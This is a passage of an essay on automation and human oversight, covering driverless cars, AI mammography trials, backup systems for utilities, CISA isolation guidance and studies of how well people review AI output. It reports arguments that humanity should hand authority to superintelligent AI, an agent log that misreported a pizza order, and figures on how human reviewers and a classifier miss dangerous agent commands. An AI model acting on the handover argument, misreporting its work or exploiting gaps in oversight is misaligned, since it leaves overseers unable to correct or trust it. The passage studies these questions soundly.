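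The main reply to the safety argument is that a good average is weak evidence about a rare, not-yet-seen failure that would strike every copy of a system together. For example, a flaw might appear only under a condition that arises about once in ten years, such as a particular error in satellite timing. (The power cut that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025 was a milder, real case.) Waymo has carried the public without drivers for about six years, and there is a 55% chance that such a condition wouldn't have arisen in that time. A bigger fleet wouldn't help much, because driving more miles in a year doesn't make the condition more likely to arise that year.

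How much a shared flaw matters depends on how much harm it could do in one night. If it caused a serious crash in one car in 50, that would be about 90 crashes across Waymo's 4,488 cars, more than the 55 serious crashes the cars have avoided so far. But at four million miles a week, the fleet avoids roughly 40 serious crashes a year, or 400 in ten years, far more than the flaw would cause. I think the objection is weaker for cars than it first looks. It is much stronger for water treatment or grid control, where one shared fault could harm a whole region.

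### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In medicine, researchers can assign patients at random, which makes comparisons between people and AI easier to trust. The largest such test in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, AI sorted the scans so that one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the rest. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

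The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial enrolled 53,043 women in the group with AI support and 52,872 in the group with the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. Earlier papers from the trial found that AI support cut the radiologists' screen reading by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

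Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026), or about 82 women against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial formally found "noninferiority", meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Screening caught about 81% of cancers with AI support and 74% without. The extra detection didn't lead to more false alarms, since epocrates reports that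 both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist from most scans, but not for dropping the last one, because every group in the trial had a radiologist. Separately, how well people and AI work together varies a good deal between tasks.

### When the professional is the bottleneck

A screening programme for 100,000 women needs 200,000 readings if two radiologists read each scan. At a round figure of 50 readings an hour, that takes 4,000 hours. A 44% cut saves 1,760 hours, about one radiologist's working year. AJMC (2026) quotes Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, as saying that radiologists could use the time for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. Automating the remaining readings would save up to 2,240 hours more. A supporter of full automation would argue that keeping radiologists on those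 readings makes patients elsewhere in the hospital wait longer.

Regulators have let machines make some medical decisions without a professional's approval. In 2018 the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. A family doctor's office can use it without an eye specialist to interpret the result. The system refers patients with signs of disease to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. But nobody routinely checks the patients it clears, and in its main trial it missed about one case in eight. Even an imperfect test helps patients who would otherwise have no eye examination at all, and that might be true of many who use the system.

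Utah went further in January 2026, with a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for some common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software worked alone. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a signature can come to harm, and a doctor who signs routine renewals has less time for difficult cases.

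Such a review would quickly reveal a common mistake but could easily miss a rare one. If the software made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 250 contained it. The error could then affect patients across the state. Utah could reduce the risk by having doctors check a random sample of renewals indefinitely, which would take far less of their time than approving every one.

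### The November 2026 dispute

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Their argument extends the one for driverless cars. If AI has proved better than people at curing disease or averting disasters, they argue, insisting on human control is unreasonable and perhaps immoral.

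Mills attributed similar thinking to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", once society has had time to adapt. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the report had conflated letting AI govern society with letting it carry out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. His view of the second was mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his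 post as saying that more freedom for AI in such tasks "will save a lot of lives" in many cases. He would accept limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, and perhaps a slower rollout where many people would lose their jobs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the post didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

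Two rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang also criticised the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that people should have "the agency over the future". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference, the same words Amodei used.

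All three therefore reject rule by AI, at least in public, while running businesses that automate more and more work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic.

The prediction that people will hand more decisions to AI is easier to defend than the claim that they should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that this expectation is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that only some of them welcome it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could bring about the change even if nobody wanted it. The case that people should hand over decisions depends on showing that AI makes better ones, which is easier for driving than for government. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but no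 comparable measure shows whether a tax is fair or a war is just.

Amodei's line between a task and governing is also hard to draw in practice. In a drought, software might divide a river's water among towns and farms. Calculating the flows is a task, but deciding whether farms or households lose water first is a political choice, and the same program could do both.

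## The case for independent backups and planned manual operation

Safety engineers and the security agencies that advise utilities worry more about what a plant can do when its usual decision-making system fails than about who makes each decision. Consider two hypothetical water plants. At the first, software sets the chlorine dose without human approval, but operators on every shift know how to disconnect it, set a fixed dose by hand and work the valves, and they do this once a month. At the second, an operator approves every change of dose, but the approval screen, backup controller and pumps all share one network. If an intruder took over that network, the second plant's operator would have no changes to approve and no other way to run the pumps. The first plant would be able to keep supplying water under manual control, even though it normally gives software more authority.

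On this view, a utility may automate as much as it likes if it also keeps a backup with different weaknesses and a crew who practise using it. This is compatible with requiring human approval for every dose or for none.

### How often a system and its backup fail together

Let p be the chance that the main system fails in a given year. Let b be the share of those failures that also disable the backup (the beta factor in reliability engineering), and q the chance that the backup fails for an unrelated reason when operators turn to it.

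1. The main system fails, with probability p.
2. In a share b of these cases, the same event disables the backup and the service stops.
3. In the remaining share, 1 − b, the operators can try the backup, which fails with probability q.
4. The chance of losing both is therefore P = p[b + (1 − b)q].

Take a main system that fails in one year out of 100, so that p = 0.01:

| Backup | b | q | P per year | Both fail about once in |
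|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and fully independent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Reliable, but shares a tenth of the failures | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00145 | 690 years |
| Independent manual operation that fails half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 years |

Sharing a tenth of the failures nearly triples the risk. Better maintenance can't remove that extra risk, because P would still be pb, or 0.001, even if the backup never failed by itself. The unpractised manual backup is the worst of the three despite being fully independent, so independence and practice are both necessary. To match the digital backup in the second row, the crew would have to succeed about 86% of the time.

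A weak manual backup is more useful as an addition to a digital backup than as a replacement for it. If the crew step in only after the backup in the second row has also failed, and they succeed half the time, P falls from 0.00145 to 0.000725.

These figures treat b as fixed, which understates the risk when someone is attacking the system. Suppose that nine out of ten failures are ordinary faults, which the digital backup survives, and one is an attack on the network it shares with the main system. That gives b = 0.1. If attacks then become as common as faults, p rises only from 0.01 to 0.018, but b rises to 0.5 and P rises more than sixfold, to 0.00945. Even the crew who fail half the time would then do slightly better than the digital backup.

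The same event can disrupt an automated system and prevent manual operation. A storm that muddies the river may also flood the road to the plant, so the crew can't reach the valves when they need them. AI struggles with cascading failures, as Sharma and Pursiainen argue, and crews also have the most to do during those failures.

A backup is much easier to test than a main system that rarely fails. Supporters of full automation reasonably argue for spending the money on a better main system instead. If AI cut p to 0.001, a plant with no backup would lose service once in 1,000 years, less often than the plant in the second row. But a utility would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that p was that low. Many plants could pool their years, but as with Waymo's fleet, that would reveal little about a rare flaw that they all shared. For a backup, 29 successful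 drills in a row would be enough for a utility to be 95% confident that q was below 0.1, at least for conditions like those of the drills, since a crew that manages on a dry morning may do worse at night in a storm.

### Backups with no computer in them

Duplicate computers give little protection against software faults because both run the same program. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion. Less than 40 seconds after launch, the backup shut down because a number was too large for the software to handle. The main unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

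A mechanical relief valve avoids the problem because it has no software. In a boiler, a spring holds the valve's disc shut until the steam pushes hard enough to lift it and escape. An intruder who controlled every computer in the building still couldn't change the pressure at which the valve opens, because someone has to adjust it by hand with a spanner. The valve can corrode or jam, though, so somebody has to test it. Adding electrical controls also brings back some of the weaknesses that a purely mechanical valve avoids. At Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, an electrically operated relief valve stuck open. Operators didn't realise for more than two hours, because the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

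In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators jointly objected to the design of the EPR, a large French reactor, because the computers for everyday control and those for emergencies had so many connections that a single fault might disable both. British regulators also wanted protection that didn't depend on computers, so the designers added a "non-computerised safety system" to the British version, which EDF is building at Hinkley Point in Somerset. The system uses hard-wired electronics and can shut the reactor down if the computers fail.

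That system is non-digital but mostly automatic, so it doesn't depend on an operator remembering what to do. People who want to preserve non-digital methods therefore want something different from people who want to preserve human control, though they often argue on the same side.

The United States has a programme to design this kind of protection into ordinary infrastructure. The Department of Energy published its strategy for "cyber-informed engineering" in 2022, and Idaho National Laboratory leads the work. Engineers start by assuming that an attacker already controls the digital system. They work out the worst the attacker could do, then change the physical equipment to prevent it or reduce the harm.

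For example, suppose the river plant treats 10 million litres a day. At its usual dose of 1.6 milligrams per litre, it uses 16 kilograms of chlorine a day, and on the night of the storm it needs 24. If engineers fit a dosing pump that can deliver only 40 kilograms a day at full speed, no command can push the dose above 4 milligrams per litre at full flow. At night, though, the town might use a quarter as much water, and the same pump at full speed would then give 16 milligrams per litre. A pump driven by the flow of the water would slow down at night and keep the limit at 4. The limit would also apply to the operators, so if they needed a much larger dose to disinfect the pipes after a burst, they would have to add it some other way.

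### Running for weeks without outside connections

CISA, the American cyber security agency, launched a programme called CI Fortify on 5 May 2026 to prepare critical infrastructure (CI) for a war or similar crisis. The agency tells operators to assume that phone networks, the internet and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the computers that control their equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA modelled the guidance on Australian advice from 2025, and that intelligence agencies fear Chinese sabotage intended to keep the West out of a war over Taiwan.

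CISA sets two aims, isolation and recovery. In isolation, an operator cuts its outside connections and keeps essential services going "for weeks to months". If that fails and attackers damage the equipment, the operator moves on to recovery. To prepare for this, CISA wants operators to keep good documentation and backups, and to practise replacing equipment and switching to manual operation. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns that recovery may itself depend on an outside connection. For instance, a replacement controller might not start until its software has contacted the manufacturer's licensing server.

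More detailed instructions followed on 28 July, from CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners. ASD's ACSC (2026) sets out six steps, which the river plant might follow like this:

1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the fewest that can deliver the service. The plant needs its pumps, filters and dosing equipment, but it can do without billing for a month.
2. Identify critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and set a target for what they need, in litres a day or megawatts.
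3. Group the equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities, and record how long each side could manage without it.
5. Build points at which staff can physically break those connections, and remove anything that the vital systems share with the rest of the organisation.
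6. Write a plan for isolating in stages, test it, and keep a copy on paper.

The second step suits electricity better than water. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that energy companies can choose to supply one customer before another, while the water sector isn't designed to do that. If a hospital shares its pipes with the rest of the town, the plant can't maintain pressure for the hospital alone, so the plant's target has to cover everyone on those pipes.

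Unplugging a cable is quick, but operating without the connection is harder, because vital equipment often depends on office systems in ways nobody has noticed. For example, control-room computers might check passwords on a server at head office, so operators can't log in once the link is cut. The agencies list similar dependencies on shared data storage, digital certificates and the signals that synchronise computers' clocks. They also want backup generators to be unreachable from less critical networks. They recommend periodically isolating all the vital systems together, since testing only some of them may miss a dependency.

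Plumb (2026), in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*, gives an example from the week of the announcement. CAF Bank, which serves British charities, suspended its online services because of a flaw in a supplier's software. It couldn't provide the same service offline, so its customers couldn't pay their staff.

Isolating in stages lets an operator respond to the first warning without disconnecting everything. In the agencies' example, a hypothetical electricity transmission company first blocks remote workers from reaching its control equipment, then blocks remote access by staff on site. Next it cuts the links between its office and control networks, then its less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage, so staff don't have to work this out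 during an attack.

Isolation also creates risks. Equipment misses security updates, and outside experts can see less of what is happening. Staff have to carry data in on memory sticks, which may be infected, and the machines that scan the sticks may be out of date too. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, says in SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* that threats often spread through trusted connections long before anyone declares a crisis. In that case, disconnecting would leave the intruder's software inside the network, although it could no longer receive new commands over the internet. The agencies therefore advise dividing the control network internally too. CISA (2026) still calls physical isolation the most "risk-effective" solution, but offers temporary measures for operators who can't achieve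 it.

CI Fortify isn't mainly about AI, but it greatly affects plants that use AI models in the cloud, because the plan calls for cutting the connections to those models. A utility that follows the guidance must therefore be able to run for weeks or months without such a model, or keep a copy on its own premises. A local copy would work without the outside connection, but it would still share the control network with everything else.

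### Keeping AI replaceable

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in control systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI. They say operators that go ahead should limit how far AI can control equipment without a human in the loop, and should have contracts that let them switch AI features off. Where possible, the control network should send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access. An AI that only receives data can still give bad advice, but it can't change equipment settings, and the equipment can keep running if the AI fails.

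The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest training people to check the AI against evidence it doesn't control, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. At the river plant, an operator could test a glass of treated water with a hand-held kit in a few minutes. The test would reveal a dose of 24 milligrams per litre whatever appeared on the screen. Such habits help staff start the backup in time and run it.

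### Plans on paper

In October 2025, the British government wrote to chief executives recommending that companies of all kinds keep physical copies of their plans for a cyberattack. According to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*, the plans should include ways for teams to communicate without work email. Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, said organisations need a plan for "how they would continue to operate without their IT" and for rebuilding it quickly.

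The centre had dealt with 429 incidents in the first nine months of the year, about as many as in a similar period the year before. But it classed 204 as nationally significant, up from 89. Attacks that year left shelves empty at Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, and stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover. An earlier attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals contributed to at least one patient's death.

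Printing a response plan costs little and keeps the instructions available if attackers encrypt the company's computers. However, a printed plan alone doesn't enable staff to work on paper. A car factory with a printed list of phone numbers can call its suppliers, but it may not know which parts to order if its stock records are on the locked computers. How much staff can do also depends on the records, tools and skills the company has kept.

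### Shelby's test for a real fallback

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a company could manage without its AI. Shelby, a researcher at Oxford, writes mainly about British financial companies, whose regulators already require them to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and to stay within that limit. Shelby argues that companies often check whether an AI system is fair and accurate without checking whether the service would continue without it.

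For each use of AI, a company would ask how much the service depends on it and what could replace it. A use is "substitutable" if the company could switch to another model or provider in reasonable time. It is "degradable" if the service could continue in reduced form, for example with people or fixed rules doing the work. If neither is possible, the use is "irreducible", and losing the AI means losing the service. An irreducible use in an important service belongs in the highest of four risk tiers, which Shelby calls "the danger zone".

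The fallback doctrine is a rule for filling in this classification honestly. A human fallback counts only if the company has enough staff for it, and those staff can still do the job without the AI and practise often enough. If the company has let any of these lapse, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", and the use is irreducible whatever the company claims in its records.

One of Shelby's illustrations is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, backed by a contact centre with enough staff to take over. If the assistant works well, the company may be tempted to cut the contact centre. To use invented numbers, suppose the company receives 10,000 questions a day, of which the assistant answers 8,000 and 40 employees answer 50 each. Answering all of them without the assistant would take 200 employees. With 40, the company still has a real fallback if no more than 2,000 of the questions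 are urgent and it can identify them. If it cuts the staff to 10 because the assistant has improved, they can answer only 500 questions a day without the assistant, even though the documented plan hasn't changed.

In another of Shelby's cases, a company replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If it keeps the old rules up to date instead of scrapping them, it has a fallback that needs very few people, so the doctrine doesn't always require manual work.

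Shelby also points out that AI can fail without stopping. A model whose accuracy has fallen still answers every request on time, so a monitor that checks only for outages will miss the failure. Operators switch to a backup only if they know the main system has failed, so an unnoticed failure has the same effect in the formula as a common-cause failure. If operators miss one failure in five, and the backup is otherwise independent with q = 0.05, P rises from 0.0005 to 0.0024. Shelby recommends that companies decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become before they treat it as failed, and test it regularly on cases with known answers. Shelby concedes that this is much harder with an outside provider's model, which may change without notice.

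The classification relies on judgement, and a manager who wants to avoid expensive work can easily call a use degradable. A drill is a better test of whether the fallback works. The company switches the assistant off for a day and checks whether the contact centre copes.

### Who would do the work?

A company can't hire people with a skill that nobody has learned. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once its automation looks likely. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that this could cause a shortage even if the predictions of automation are wrong. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. Price thinks the advice looks premature a decade later, and hospitals would now be short of radiologists if people had followed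 it.

Price cites COBOL, a programming language that many government systems still use but few courses teach, as a historical warning. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to bring COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits going. Price wants governments to prepare for such shortages by supporting efforts to teach and preserve skills in essential jobs, so that they have a reserve of workers to call on.

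The states were lucky to have the retired programmers, who had learned COBOL in ordinary jobs. A workforce that uses AI from the start produces no such group. A reserve would then have to train people for work they might never do and keep them in practice, which costs more than calling back someone who did the job for thirty years.

### Cost and small operators

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees once holidays and sickness are included. A plant that needed two extra people on duty at all times for manual operation would have to hire about ten. Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people, and many couldn't afford to hire even one.

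The formula can be used to estimate roughly what a backup is worth. Suppose losing its water supply for two weeks would cost a small town $20 million, including the harm to people's health. If the town has a digital backup that shares a tenth of the main system's failures, adding a crew that succeeds half the time reduces the yearly risk by 0.000725. This reduction is worth $14,500 a year, enough for drills and some hand tools but not for a new employee. If attacks were as common as faults, as in the earlier example, the same crew would be worth $94,500 a year. It therefore makes sense for a small town to train its existing staff in manual operation, but a dedicated backup crew would be hard to justify unless attacks became frequent.

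Many small utilities would have to start with more basic measures. By October 2026 attackers had hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment should never have been connected to the internet, and that some of it had a default password or none. The equipment also wasn't separated from the utilities' other networks. Changing a password or unplugging a device costs almost nothing, and ASD's ACSC describes separation as a series of steps that each bring some improvement. Small plants also have the advantage of fewer connections to map and, often, an operator who knows every valve.

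Neighbouring towns can share trained crews, which spreads the cost but helps little when an attack hits all of them at once. The agencies expect competition for fuel, chemicals and specialists in a crisis, and advise operators to check in advance whether their contracts give them priority. The smallest customers will often be served last.

Outside help is limited. CI Fortify is voluntary, though Crowell & Moring expect regulators, insurers and courts to ask after an incident whether a company followed it. CISA has begun assessing operators' ability to run in isolation, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations have badly depleted the regional offices that would do much of this work. The agency has permission to hire 329 people for critical vacancies. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on roundtables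 with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and calls for making the ability to keep operating a central aim of American policy on AI security. The coalition's members include companies that sell security products and would gain from the spending, but small utilities are poorly protected regardless.

Acting early may be the best answer to the objection about cost. In their December 2026 agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, creating cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They call on governments and businesses to apply established methods for making new technology resilient while AI is still entering infrastructure, before changes become too difficult or expensive. They think current enthusiasm for AI is strong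 enough to withstand the cost.

A single valve illustrates their timing argument. A town fitting a motor to the valve this year can choose a model that also has a handwheel, for a small extra cost. Adding one in ten years may mean shutting the main, digging up the road and replacing the valve, and by then the operator who used to turn it by hand may have retired.

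## Whether human reviewers catch automated errors

A manual fallback such as a handwheel is useful only once somebody notices that the motor, or the software driving it, has gone wrong. Many organisations rely on a person to notice, either by watching the system or by approving its decisions. Long before the current generation of AI, psychologists doubted that people could do this job well, and experiments from 2026 largely support them. Reviewers respond to failures they can see but miss most of the ones they would have to look for, although the way an organisation arranges the job affects how well they do.

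### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained how computer control could make an operator's job harder. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator, mainly watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires manual skills that fade without use.

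Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

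Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgement is a poor test if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough.

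At the river plant, an operator could reject a dose of 24 milligrams per litre on sight, but nobody could tell by looking that a dose of 2.4 should have been 2.1. The argument is weaker when the operator has information the computer lacks, such as that a contractor has just cut through a main.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. A pump that works a little harder each day will keep the pressure normal while a leak gets worse. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

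### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the driver had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict her path. The driver looked up about one second before the collision. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

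One distracted driver proves little by itself, since people also look at phones in ordinary cars. But an ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane if the driver looks away, which warns the driver to look up, while the test car stayed in its lane whether or not anyone was watching. Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one some months earlier, so the driver had no colleague to object to the phone. The board criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

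### Blame without control

Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with the Uber crash and asks who is to blame when a self-driving car kills someone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. The Uber driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 that the company wasn't criminally liable. The driver had a working brake pedal, though, so the case only partly fits the idea.

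Three Mile Island fits it better. Operators there shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish doesn't dispute that the operators made mistakes, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and an indirect reading misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

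Green (2021) takes the argument from accidents to government. After surveying 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, Green concluded that such policies can do harm, for the following reasons:

1. An agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair.
2. The rules allow it, provided that a person oversees the decisions.
3. People can't reliably correct the algorithm's mistakes.
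4. The agency therefore gets to use the algorithm although the safeguard doesn't work, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

A defender of these policies could say that even a weak reviewer stops some errors. That is a good reply if the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, but not if it got permission because of the promised human oversight. The third step is a factual claim that matters wherever a law or military rule relies on a human reviewer.

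### Experiments with older systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

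On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. The average conceals a large split. Where people were better than the AI, working together gained 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lost 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

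| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

People who judged 100 hotel reviews with an AI's help got four fewer right than if they had accepted every AI answer. When they identified 100 birds, they got 17 more right than if they had done so. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human review will lose value in each field where AI becomes better than the reviewers. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

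These experiments used technology that is now outdated, and their results varied enormously. They also mostly measured average performance, which counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who lowers accuracy by four points may still be worth having if they correct the mistakes that would kill people.

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice come closer to testing a safeguard. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on a standard scale, with a suggestion attached to each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

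| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to hospitals. Some of the effect may not be specific to AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made physicians worse at reading chest X-rays whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

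The mammography result is compatible with the good outcomes of the Swedish screening trial described earlier. If an AI's suggestions were wrong once in 100 cases, the most experienced radiologists would classify 81.9% of mammograms correctly, against 82.3% with perfect suggestions. Automation bias would barely affect the average because it would do harm only in the one case in 100 where the AI was wrong and the hospital was relying on the radiologist to disagree.

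### Reviewing AI agents in 2026

Current AI agents return finished work that looks right, which makes their errors hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, it made an error that failed an automatic check, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it made a "silent" error that passed the check. The instructions warned everyone that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

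Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice in delegating work doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

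Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another, a participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket contained only two.

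The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed something. With only twelve participants, the study could not rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. The pizza order suggests a simpler remedy of checking the basket itself instead of the agent's account of it.

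The largest test was run by Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each tester's session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

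Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the overlap between the two kinds of review is striking. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Keeping a person to click through every request would have added very little to the automated check. (The classifier has its own weaknesses, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.)

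Approval requests give no protection when they annoy people enough to disable them, and many users had already done so. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

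### Ten errors in 10,000 decisions

Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions a month and ten of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound decisions. The reviewer stops six errors but also rejects about 200 sound decisions, so only about one rejection in 34 is justified. A manager who looked at this record would see someone who objects often and is nearly always wrong, and might tell the reviewer to object less.

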